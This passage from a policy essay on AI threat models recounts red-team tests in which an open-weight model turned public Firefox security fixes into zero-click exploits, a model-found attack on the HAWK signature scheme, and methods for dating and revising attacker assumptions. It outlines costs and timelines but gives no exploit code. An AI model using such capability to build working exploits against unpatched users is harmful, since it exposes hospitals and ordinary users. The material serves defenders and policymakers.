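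Epoch AI then tested GLM-5.3 against real releases of Firefox. The test, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each release, the model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It could use only information that was public when Mozilla released that version.

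GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like attackers, and no company that hosted the model, including Z.ai, refused or intervened.

The $1,000 figure applies to someone who already has a working setup, which one group could build and then sell or give away. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research altogether, including early tests and experiments to build a realistic offline copy of the target. Spread over six versions, that is about $17,000 each. A criminal starting from nothing might spend less, because they don't need to run a careful experiment, or more, if they lack the skills of Epoch AI's staff.

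The six successes were also not fully independent. Against the most recent versions of Firefox, the model needed a second flaw, which was not public, to get past the browser's protections, and it appears to have used the same one in each of those attacks. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later versions should be harder to attack. The model's use of a non-public flaw is also worrying because a defender who hid every fix until release day would have stopped only half of the attack.

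Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none worked. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November. The Chrome result therefore applies only to GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and a defender who wants to rely on Chrome's resistance in 2027 will need a new test.

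For Firefox, at least, the old assumption about skill and money no longer holds. A threat model for open-source software should now assume that an attacker can turn a published fix into an attack within about two days. If a fix is public for a week before users get it, attackers have about five days to use it, plus however long people take to install the update. Attacks on software with private source code may take a little longer to develop. Mythos Preview could work from Windows programs without the source code, but Epoch AI had not tested whether open-weight models could.

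The experiment did not involve novices, so it did not test how much skill an attacker needs. Epoch AI's researchers chose the target, built the test environment and wrote the instructions. Active Site's laboratory trial had shown that beginners using a model can do much worse than the model does by itself. Hacking probably depends less on the user than laboratory work does, and the hacker in Addis Ababa got good results from vague requests. Still, "someone with $1,000" is an incomplete description of this attacker, who also needs a working setup.

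### The dispute over an open Mythos

Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, while also giving defenders some help. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagreed. Lambert had treated an open model at Mythos level as a more serious question than earlier fears about open weights in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a post written after the April announcement, because cyberattacks were a tangible danger and much of the earlier worry was hypothetical. By early autumn, when GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect, Lambert was more confident and argued that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine", with more hacking but no sudden change in kind.

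Black October, as some people called it, brought a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP2Shell and others affecting GitLab, a service where programmers store code. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but was nervous about it. Lambert wrote that "fine" was a fair word for people who had expected a difficult period but understated the trouble for everyone else. Lambert also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had described a new era of instability without predicting disaster.

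Lambert has a point about the predictions. In April Rob Wiblin, who hosts an AI podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. By the end of October, a model about as good at building exploits had been public for two months, and public infrastructure had not collapsed. To that extent, the more alarming forecasts look wrong, or at least early.

But a quiet September is weak evidence of what would have happened in April. Defenders had almost five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights appeared, and they used the time to look for the flaws that such a model would find. If Mythos had been open in April, attackers could have used it on software that nobody had yet searched in this way. Lambert's argument holds only if the defenders' work made little difference, which seems unlikely given that it involved more than 10,000 flaws.

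The two sides also tend to talk about different things. The tests measure capability, which is now hard to dispute, but not whether criminals use it. Lambert points out that Epoch AI's exploit would be only part of a real attack, since the attacker would still have to get people to visit the web page. Anthropic made a similar point about the results of its June study. Attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, though people who could build the exploit had usually been the hardest to find.

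Just Security notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws. At that rate, they would exploit 500 to 600 out of 10,000. But the rate was low partly because few people could build exploits. It could rise if building one takes $1,000 and two days, since attackers may then bother with flaws they used to ignore.

Known cases of use did not yet provide much evidence about GLM-5.3. In the week of its announcement, researchers at the company Dream reported that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents, according to Axios. The attackers could not have downloaded GLM-5.3, because Z.ai had not yet published the weights. "Open-source agents" can also mean the harness and not the model inside it. The hacker in Addis Ababa used only closed models. October's disclosures provided little evidence either, because the disclosure of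 a flaw doesn't show that anyone attacked it or which model, if any, found it. Many of the disclosures may have come from defenders who were searching harder than before.

No GLM-5.3 campaign has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that there was none. Unlike the criminals who used Claude Code in 2025, someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server leaves the developer no records, and investigators who discover a theft may never learn which model was used. Attackers also need time to adopt a new tool.

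The harm is even harder to assess. Lambert thought it had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital services, whose security teams were strained but coping. Lambert also gave little weight to the Binance theft, since cryptocurrency companies were losing large sums to hackers long before these models existed.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminal groups aren't held up by any single task. They need help with many ordinary ones, and an agent they can run privately gives them that help at every stage of a break-in. On this view, the attention to exploits is misplaced. The important date was 16 June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and matching Mythos Preview added comparatively little. Uren's case supports Saxe to some extent, since models well short of Mythos were enough to break into 14 companies.

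Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will use open models to hack people, but argues that society can bear it. Some dangers must be dealt with in advance because they give no warning, it argues, whereas criminal hacking causes visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars of it, and people can then respond. This is a sensible way to rank risks, but it depends on the response being quick, since a hospital that loses its records for a week still has patients to treat in the meantime. It also can't include the obvious step of withdrawing GLM-5.3, because the model's weights are already public.

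Supporters of open models reply that defenders benefit too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can then stop millions, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated. For Firefox, Delangue's argument holds only after Mozilla has shipped the fix and users have installed it, and Epoch AI's attacks took place before that.

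### What defenders did with the time

In 2025 Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the time available to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She argued against making non-proliferation the main answer to AI misuse, because a given capability gets steadily cheaper to reproduce and keeping it from everyone would take increasingly intrusive control. Delaying its spread is easier, and is valuable if people use the time to become harder to attack. On this view, a programme like Glasswing can succeed even if Uren is right that restriction cannot last, because it only has to delay attackers long enough for defenders to prepare.

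Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic later added partners, many of them companies and non-profits whose code many other organisations depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains its estimate that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing these partners was sensible because fixing flaws in their code also protects organisations outside Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak, and in June it began another with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software. Even Z.ai said that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects.

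This is a much better result than OpenAI got from holding back GPT-2 for nine months, which mainly gave researchers time to study detection. In 2026 the defenders had access to the restricted model and a specific task to use it for.

But after a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix, test it and publish it, and then every user has to install it. A popular open-source project may have two or three volunteers to deal with hundreds of new reports. The small hospital described at the beginning had no access to Mythos Preview. It benefits from Glasswing only if the supplier of its records software took part or uses components that somebody else repaired, and only once the hospital installs the new version.

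The patch gap, the delay between when a fix is published and when users install it, makes this worse. Each fix that defenders publish also gives an attacker with GLM-5.3 a hint about the flaw, so a successful search for flaws increases the danger until users install the updates. Some of that danger was unavoidable once open-weight models could read the fixes. The share of users running a fixed version would be a better measure of safety than the number of flaws found during the window, which could rise for a while even as users became less safe.

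Browser developers did shorten the gap by shipping Firefox and Chrome updates every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is enough when an exploit takes less than two days. They recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the public release faster, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. All of this was possible in April. Anthropic's June study had shown publicly, more than two months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, that a model could turn Firefox fixes into exploits, yet the attacks still worked on six versions in a row.

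Defenders seem to have used the window well for finding flaws, but less well for changing how fixes reach people. The search for flaws could start the day Anthropic gave them the model, but changing how fixes are delivered requires thousands of organisations to change their habits, and five months is very little time for that. A hospital that tests each update for a month before installing it was reasonably careful under the old assumption, but is now exposed for most of that month.

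A new gap between restricted and open-weight models had already opened. In August, by Z.ai's own figures, Mythos 5 was far ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits, and only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.

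## How to date a threat model and decide when to revise it

For decades, cryptographers have put dates on their assumptions about attackers. The simplest attack on a cipher is to try every possible key. Cryptographers can calculate how much computing this takes for a given key length and estimate when an attacker will be able to afford it, so they know roughly when that length will become too short.

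### How long a key should last

In 2001 Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, turned this habit into a method with four inputs:

- **Life span:** the year until which the data must stay secret.
- **Security margin:** how hard an attack has to be. Users express this as the last year in which they would have trusted DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, which had a 56-bit key.
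- **Computing:** how fast attackers' computers and budgets grow.
- **Cryptanalysis:** how fast people find better methods of attack.

By default, the method assumes that DES was good enough for business until 1982, that a dollar buys twice as much computing every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. For ciphers in which both sides share one key, it also assumes that nobody finds anything better than trying every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the length needed in year *y* is

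bits = 56 + (*y* − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10).

Cheaper computing adds two-thirds of a bit a year, and bigger budgets add a tenth.

Suppose a hospital in 2001 wants to encrypt records that must stay secret until 2030. The 48 years from 1982 to 2030 add 36.8 bits to DES's 56, so the hospital needs a 93-bit key. If its security officer thinks DES was adequate until 1992, the same formula gives 86 bits. Anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change one number and see how the result changes, which most AI threat models don't allow.

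RSA, a widely used public-key system, needs much longer keys because an attacker can break it by splitting a large number into its two prime factors, which can be done much faster than by trying every possibility. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that better methods would halve the work every 18 months, on top of the savings from cheaper computing. For 2030 they recommended 2,493 bits. They also gave a lower figure, 2,016 bits, for users who measure an attack in dollars instead of operations, since they expected the equipment for factoring to cost more. Both figures come from the same model, so the recommended key length depends on which resource limits the attacker.

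NIST, the US standards institute, publishes simpler rules. It rates each system's strength in bits and says how long each strength is acceptable. RSA with a 2,048-bit key has a strength of 112 bits, according to *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020). AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) reproduces NIST's timetable, which lets organisations use that strength to protect data through 2030. From 2031 they may use it only to read data protected earlier.

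NIST has since proposed to change the date. Its 2024 draft (copy published by NAESB, an American energy standards body) would discourage 112-bit public-key systems after 2030 and ban them after 2035. NIST's published reason is that everyone has to move to quantum-resistant algorithms anyway. The draft would also ban stronger RSA keys after 2035, because a large quantum computer would break them as well. Regenscheid (2026), a NIST official, still described this timetable as a proposal in March 2026. An expiry date can therefore move for reasons that have nothing to do with how strong attackers are.

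NIST also plans to take the dates out of its main guide to managing keys and refer readers to a separate document, according to the announcement of the new draft (Barker and Barker, 2025). AI researchers could easily do the same by keeping a threat model's dates in a one-page list, which is much easier to update than a paper. The reasoning in a threat model may last for years while its dates need changing every few months.

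The dates in Lenstra and Verheul's table have been very cautious so far. In September 2026 Eric Lu announced that RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, had been factored. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts the strength of a key that size at about 74 bits. Lenstra and Verheul's table would have retired such a key around 1997, some 29 years earlier. They meant their figures as lower bounds and assumed that secret work was many years ahead of published work, so the gap doesn't show that they were wrong. According to Scientific American, Lu disclosed very little about the method, so it is unclear how much of the result came from computing power and how much from a new idea.

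That much caution would do far more harm in AI than in cryptography. A longer key makes a computer work slightly harder, while excessive caution in AI can keep a useful model from everybody for years.

### HAWK and the limits of a date

Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make any of these systems much weaker than expected, or useless. This had happened in the 1980s, when a new type of attack suddenly broke a popular family of ciphers. Their formula accounts for gradual change, and they left out systems they thought might fail this way.

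A recent example of such a failure is HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was intended to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate to become an American standard. It advanced to the third round of the competition on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). On 28 July Anthropic published an attack on it found by Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their candidate the next day (The Hacker News, 2026).

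HAWK hides its secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the grid that nobody had exploited, and using it roughly halves the size of the hardest calculation in an attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the expected work to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At the rate Lenstra and Verheul allowed for cheaper computing and bigger budgets, that 26-bit drop would have taken 34 years.

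The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break. But their keys would have to be twice as long to give the security the designers promised, which removes much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person running it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave the kind of advice a project manager would. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, points out that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients of the attack. NIST had also said that the mathematical assumption behind HAWK needed more study. People knew where to look, but they could not have predicted from the history of the subject that the answer would come in July 2026.

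A month earlier, in June, four researchers had published what would have been a far more serious attack on HAWK if four unproven assumptions were true. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attack worked in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a very small version of the problem and in none of 51 attempts on the next size up, and one of the assumptions turned out to be wrong. Anyone who had dropped HAWK because of the June paper would have made the right decision for the wrong reason. An alarming announcement is enough reason to start checking a threat model, but not to rewrite it.

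Lenstra and Verheul assumed that people would keep finding new attacks at about the same pace as from 1970 to 1999. That pace depended on how many experts there were and what they chose to study. If a non-specialist with $100,000 can now do the work of some of those experts, the assumption is out of date for every system, especially those that few people have examined. Anthropic thinks many ciphers in use have had too little scrutiny.

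Researchers can't predict when someone will have a new idea, but they can specify in a threat model which discovery would overturn it and what to do if that happens. NIST already advises organisations to plan for broken algorithms as well as more powerful computers. The HAWK case went well because nobody was using HAWK. Withdrawing it from millions of medical devices would have taken years.

AI threat models need both an expiry date and a list of events that trigger an earlier revision. Prices fall steadily enough to justify an expiry date. But GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap with Mythos Preview in a single release, after new post-training on an old base model, and a trend line would not have predicted when that would happen.

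### Describing the attacker before the test

An expiry date is of little use on a description like "low-skilled actor", because nobody can tell when it has stopped being true. The form Zhang proposed for describing attackers helps because it grades six attributes separately. Zhang wants evaluators to complete it before they test a model and then stick to it, much as medical researchers register how they will analyse a trial before they see the results. If a model fails a task in five attempts but succeeds within a hundred, the result depends on how patient and well-funded the attacker is, and evaluators who decide that after seeing the scores can choose the attacker that gives the result they want.

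Zhang gives two completed examples.

| Attribute | Radicalised researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | runs models independently | builds software around models |
| Knowledge of the subject | some specific expertise | knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | works alone | five people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | a university laboratory | its own dedicated systems |
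| Money | under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | one to six months | one day to one week |

A policy might classify both the researcher and the criminals as "moderately capable", but they require different tests. The researcher already knows the science, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning, with trained biologists as participants. The criminals lack knowledge of their targets, so a test should measure how much of that knowledge a model supplies over several sessions.

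The grades are still open to dispute. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which should earn the lowest grade for skill with AI, but the grade on the form is the second-lowest. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but their grade is for attackers who own it. Even the form's inventor can make these mistakes, so evaluators should record the facts behind each grade as well as the grade itself.

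Zhang took the boundaries between the grades from real cases where possible. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. The boundaries for time are less reliable because they combine how long American terrorists spent planning with how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed. Zhang accepts that these are different things.

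These cases can't show how much an attacker's money will buy next year. Magic's policy of July 2024 described a student with $1 million to spend on computing. If prices have kept falling at the rate Puri measured, the same work would cost about $40,000 in December 2026. That would move it from the top of Zhang's "moderate" budget to "low", the same grade as the terrorist plots, so attackers with low budgets could afford it. A completed form therefore needs a date, and somebody has to reconsider from time to time what an attacker with those grades can do.

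Companies don't seem to revisit their threat models very often. Zhang's survey of twelve developers lists the date of each policy, and on 21 April 2026 eight of the twelve were more than a year old, with Magic's the oldest. A company may review a policy and leave it unchanged, so an old date doesn't prove neglect, but readers can't tell which happened. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no descriptions of attackers, even though they, unlike closed developers, can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

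### When AI moves an attacker up a tier

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights from thieves takes a different approach and ranks whole groups. Zhang summarises its five tiers:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals who take opportunities as they arise. A typical case is one person who is good at information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
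4. Ordinary operations by institutions with leading hacking abilities, such as intelligence agencies.
5. Top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions.

A company can use the tiers to describe its security, for example by saying that it can keep out everyone up to the third tier. The ranking works because headcount, money, knowledge and time usually go together. AI can change that by giving an attacker knowledge and some of the labour without the other resources. The hacker in Addis Ababa seems to have had an amateur's skill but got into at least 14 companies, which is more than an amateur would normally manage. A model can't easily provide a bribed employee or access to a building, though, so a lone attacker with a very good model is still not equivalent to a syndicate.

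The lower tiers also contain many more people. Suppose there are 50 criminal syndicates and 1,000 professionals working alone. If AI lets just 5 percent of the professionals do what a syndicate does, the number of attackers at that level doubles, even though the typical professional is no more dangerous. A defender who asks only whether AI has raised the average attacker by a tier will miss this increase.

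Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 contains an assumption that AI could undermine in this way. The company expects groups with low to medium resources to gain the most from a model's help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but considers them unlikely to pose a serious threat of stealing its weights at the level of RAND's third tier. This assumption was fair when hacking skill was scarce, but it is weaker now that such a group can download a model that builds exploits. A company whose biological safeguards rely on this assumption should revise them when hacking models improve, even if nothing has changed in biology.

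When models improve, revising a dated statement of what each tier can achieve is probably better than moving groups up and down the list. The tiers themselves can stay defined by people, money and time, which change slowly. "A professional with $10,000" then means the same thing in 2024 and 2026.

### Calendar reviews and review triggers

A calendar review happens on a fixed date whether or not anything has changed, while a review trigger depends on an event. Official rules now use both, though they contain little about attackers in particular.

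California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also describe any criteria that trigger an update, but the law lets them choose the criteria.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to reassess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. In the report on each model, they must explain why they consider its risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs. For their most capable models, they generally have to update it every six months even if none of them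 occurs.

Naming those conditions resembles what the GPT-3 paper did voluntarily in 2020, when it said that better reliability would change its conclusion, but now somebody has to act on them. Whether this works depends on how precise the conditions are, and a company that dislikes revising its reports has a strong incentive to keep the conditions vague.

The companies' frameworks mostly consist of triggers based on their own models' scores. If a score crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe Google DeepMind's version, in which the company forecasts when a model will reach a threshold and prepares the safeguards in time. They also propose identifying the main assumptions behind a claim that safeguards are sufficient and having a separate team try to break them. This is good practice,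 but a threshold on a company's own model does not detect changes in what attackers can get elsewhere.

Zhang's proposal has the same gap. Outside auditors would check a developer's description of attackers whenever it updated its framework, and check its tests whenever it released a model. Zhang compares this with ISO 9001, a quality standard under which companies renew their certificates every three years, and argues that audits tied to events need no such renewal because they leave no interval for drift to build up. But both events depend on the developer. If a developer neither updates its framework nor releases a model for a year while three rivals publish weights, no audit takes place, and its description of attackers can become badly outdated.

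Scheduled reviews catch changes that nobody thought to name in advance, but they catch them late. If important events are equally likely at any time of year, an annual review catches them six months late on average. Estimates of the open-weight lag run from about 3 to 10 months, so much of the time to prepare may be gone by then. A developer that reviewed its threat model every January would not consider Mythos Preview (April 2026), GLM-5.2 (June) or the weights of GLM-5.3 (by early September) until January 2027.

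A scheduled review doesn't force anybody to act. The US government was supposed to review DES every five years, but according to Lenstra and Verheul, some companies still relied on it in the late 1990s. In 1997, volunteers on the internet found a DES key in about four months. A year later, a $130,000 machine could find one in 112 hours.

Triggers are faster if somebody is watching for them. A usable trigger needs a test that outsiders can run, a score that sets it off, and a person who has to respond by a deadline. It also helps to have two triggers. For the hospital attack, the first might be that at least one model can write it, even if only selected companies can use that model. The preparation window starts then, and the hospital should begin fixing its software. The second is that a downloadable model can write the attack, at which point any plan that relies on the monitored service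 has failed. A defender who sets only the second trigger loses the months of preparation time between the two.

I would not choose between the two methods, because they fail in different ways.

### Relaxing safeguards after a rival's release

Most revisions make a threat model stricter, but some frameworks also let a developer loosen its safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows this if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully add to that risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause.

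There is a reasonable case for relaxing the rules on a model once people can download an equally good one. Strict rules no longer stop criminals, who can use the other model, but they still hinder everyone else, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack on its systems. If customers leave a careful company for a careless one, any misuse also moves to where perhaps nobody is monitoring it. And a company that can never relax its rules may be less willing to set strict ones.

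The usual objection is that small marginal risks add up. In the earlier invented example, ten releases each raised attackers' success rate by a permitted 3 percentage points. Together they raised it from 10 percent to 40 percent, and nobody was responsible for the total.

Zhang raises the related problem that developers don't share a baseline. If one company compares its model with a search engine and another compares its own with the latest open-weight release, both can report "little added risk" and mean different things.

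A clause like OpenAI's can let one careless company set the level of safeguards for the whole industry. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and two careful companies are at 90 when a third releases a comparable model at 20. Both careful companies are then allowed to drop to 21. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival prevents a race to zero, but it hardly restrains anyone if the rival's model is open-weight, because users can remove that model's refusals and almost any safeguard on a hosted service would be stronger.

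Whether a rival's model is "comparable" also depends on which ability is being compared. By September 2026 GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but the evidence suggested it was weaker at carrying out attacks from start to finish. A company that relaxed all its safeguards because GLM-5.3 could build exploits would have given attackers something new. It would be safer to relax safeguards only for the specific ability that the rival's model offers at a similar price and with similar ease of use. GPT-3's history shows how much ease of use can matter even when the underlying ability is old.

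It should also matter whether the rival can withdraw its model. Published weights can't be recalled, so a developer that relaxes its safeguards in response is adjusting to a lasting change. But a rival's hosted service may get better filters next month, leaving the developer with the weaker safeguards. A clause could address this by making any relaxation expire after, say, three months unless the developer shows that the rival's model is still available and still unprotected.

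None of this keeps the total risk from growing. To do that, somebody also has to measure risk against a fixed date. In the same example, a cap of 10 points above the starting level would have allowed three releases and stopped the fourth. This is unfair to the fourth developer, whose model is no worse than the others, and it achieves little if competitors ignore the cap. A single company can't solve that, so a cap would have to come from a government or an agreement among developers. But any company could now publish both the risk its model adds to today's level and the total increase since a fixed date.

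### A record for the hospital paper

The invented paper about hospital software made five assumptions about its attacker. Suppose its authors finished testing on 10 February 2026, and the first model able to write the attack was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five days earlier. Their record might look like this, with all test results and costs invented:

| Assumption | Evidence and its date | Review trigger | Expiry date | Responsible |
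|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access:** attackers can reach a capable model only through a monitored service | The best downloadable model failed in all 50 attempts, 10 February 2026 | A downloadable model succeeds once in 50 attempts, or a developer announces the release of one that might | 5 May 2026 | Lead author |
| **Money:** attackers have at most $10,000 and can't train such a model | Training one costs about $10 million, 10 February 2026 | The cost falls below $1 million | 10 February 2032 | Second author |
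| **Skill:** attackers can't alter a model | Nobody has published an altered version of a capable model, 10 February 2026 | Same as for access | 5 May 2026 | Lead author |
| **Time:** the company closes an attacker's account within three days | Staff closed 19 of 20 test accounts in that time, 10 February 2026 | The company changes its monitoring, or a known attacker keeps an account for over a week | 10 August 2026 | Third author |
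| **Tools:** attackers use the best free harness | The authors used it in all their tests, 10 February 2026 | A new free harness doubles a model's success rate | 10 May 2026 | Third author |

The last row differs from the original paper, which assumed that the attacker copied code by hand from a chat window. That assumption was already false by February 2026, because anyone could get software that let a model work by itself. An author who has to write down evidence and a date for each assumption is quite likely to notice this kind of mistake before publication.

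The expiry date for the access assumption is counted from the release of Opus 4.6, using Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate that open-weight models were three months behind on average. The skill assumption expires at the same time, because other people publish altered versions of a capable model soon after its weights come out. The date for the money assumption is based on the assumption that training costs fall tenfold every two years, which would reduce $10 million to $10,000 in six years. There is no trend for predicting how long a company will keep monitoring its users well, so the six months given for the time assumption is only a sensible interval for checking again.

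So the money assumption could last 24 times as long as the access assumption, and a single date for the whole paper would be wrong for at least one of them. The money assumption is also almost useless without the access assumption, because an attacker who can download a capable model doesn't need the money to train one. The authors should note such dependencies in the record, so that nobody sees three unexpired rows out of five and concludes that the paper is mostly current.

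On 16 June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which roughly matched Opus 4.6 at hacking in AISI's short tests. The access assumption would have expired six weeks earlier. If the lead author had rerun the test in May, the downloadable models would presumably have failed again, and the author could have renewed the assumption for a short period. GLM-5.2 would then have set off the trigger in June.

The paper's measurements remain usable after an expiry date, much as NIST lets organisations go on reading old data with keys that they may no longer use to protect new data. It is still true that staff closed 19 of 20 accounts, but nobody should cite the paper as evidence that the hospital is safe until the responsible person has tested the assumption again. That person should be a named individual with a deputy, since the lead author may well have changed jobs by May.

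## How an evaluation can forecast what attackers will have

With an expiry date, readers know when to recheck an assumption about attackers. Evaluators can also test a system against the attackers its users will face later, so that the findings stay valid for longer. That requires a forecast, and forecasts about AI have a poor record. But without one, anyone who relies on the evaluation next year is assuming that attackers have gained nothing in the meantime.

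The authors of the invented hospital paper could build a forecast into their work in five steps:

1. Choose the period the finding must cover. If the software's supplier needs nine months to ship a fix and hospitals need three more to install it, the finding has to hold for a year, or it will run out before anyone can act on it.
2. List what the attacker has, which in the hospital paper means access to models, money, skill, time and tools.
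3. Forecast each of these for the end of the period, when attackers will usually be strongest, and give a range. Some barely change. A gang with a week to spare in 2026 will probably still have a week in 2027, but it will have better models and its money will go further.
4. Test the safeguards against the forecast attacker as well as today's. If they stop only today's attacker, the authors know that their finding will expire.
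5. Report what would change the conclusion and when. "The safeguards are adequate" becomes "The safeguards are adequate until somebody can download a model that writes this attack, which we expect in four to nine months."

The third step is the hard one, and model access is usually the most important part of it.

### Estimating the date of access

The basic relation is a sum:

date of attacker access = date the frontier reached the capability + open-weight lag + time to build usable tools.

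If a closed model can already do the task, the first term is a known date. To work out how long defenders have, evaluators should use the day defenders learned of the capability, not the day the developer privately discovered it. If no model can do the task yet, evaluators have to forecast this term too.

The second term is the lag, for which recent estimates run from about 3 to 10 months.

The third is the time it takes to turn downloaded weights into a working tool, for example by building a harness. This can be close to zero, since a harness built for GLM-5.2 may run GLM-5.3 with few changes. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox suggest an upper limit of two months for a skilled, well-funded group. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*, and Mozilla had fixed a flaw that the attacks used by 27 October. Less skilled attackers have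 to wait until someone gives them the tools, and there is little evidence on how long that takes.

All three terms are uncertain, so the answer should be a range. If the lag is 4 to 7 months and tool-building takes 0 to 3, the total is between 4 and 10 months. It is unlikely to be near either end, because both terms would have to be extreme in the same direction. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two terms are independent, there is a 90 percent chance that the total falls between about 5 and 9 months.

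When an open-weight model arrives and how long people then take to build tools around it may not be independent. A model may arrive early because it is unusually good at programming, in which case it will also help people build the tools. A hospital that would suffer badly from preparing too late should plan for the early end of the forecast range either way.

A forecast for attackers who run models entirely at home needs a longer lag. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory to run, far more than a gaming card holds. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the lag for home models at up to a year. If that trend holds for hacking, a home model comparable to Mythos Preview would arrive by April 2027.

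### Example: when would attackers match Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and in July AISI published its lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking. Adding that lag to the announcement date puts the release of comparable weights between 7 August and 7 November. This forecast leaves out tool-building because it concerns only when the weights would appear. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits, came out on 28 August, 143 days after the announcement.

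The forecast succeeds, but one success proves little because it could easily be luck. Someone who knew nothing, and thought every day in the year after the announcement equally likely, would have given the 92-day window a 25 percent chance of containing the right date.

The calculation also applies the lag to an unusually large jump, although AISI had warned against doing so. The forecast may have come out right because large jumps take no longer to match than other improvements, or because Z.ai happened to make unusually fast progress that summer. We can't tell which from one case.

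The forecast would have failed with a slightly different input, such as AISI's range for most of 2025. That range was 6 to 10 months, which would have given 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027. Neither range comes with a probability, and the newer one covers only one model, GLM-5.2.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, which completed the simulated company network The Last Ones in one of ten runs (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, 11 days before the forecast window opened. If completing the network at least once counts as a match, attackers got the capability earlier than the forecast allowed.

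But Mythos Preview completed the same network in six runs out of ten, so a forecaster who wanted similar reliability would not have counted Kimi K3. A forecaster who cared about exploits would not have counted it either, because it achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading closed models averaged 20. Three sensible criteria lead to different conclusions about the same model, so anyone choosing among them after the fact can make the forecast look right or wrong.

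### Example: what will a $1,000 attack cost?

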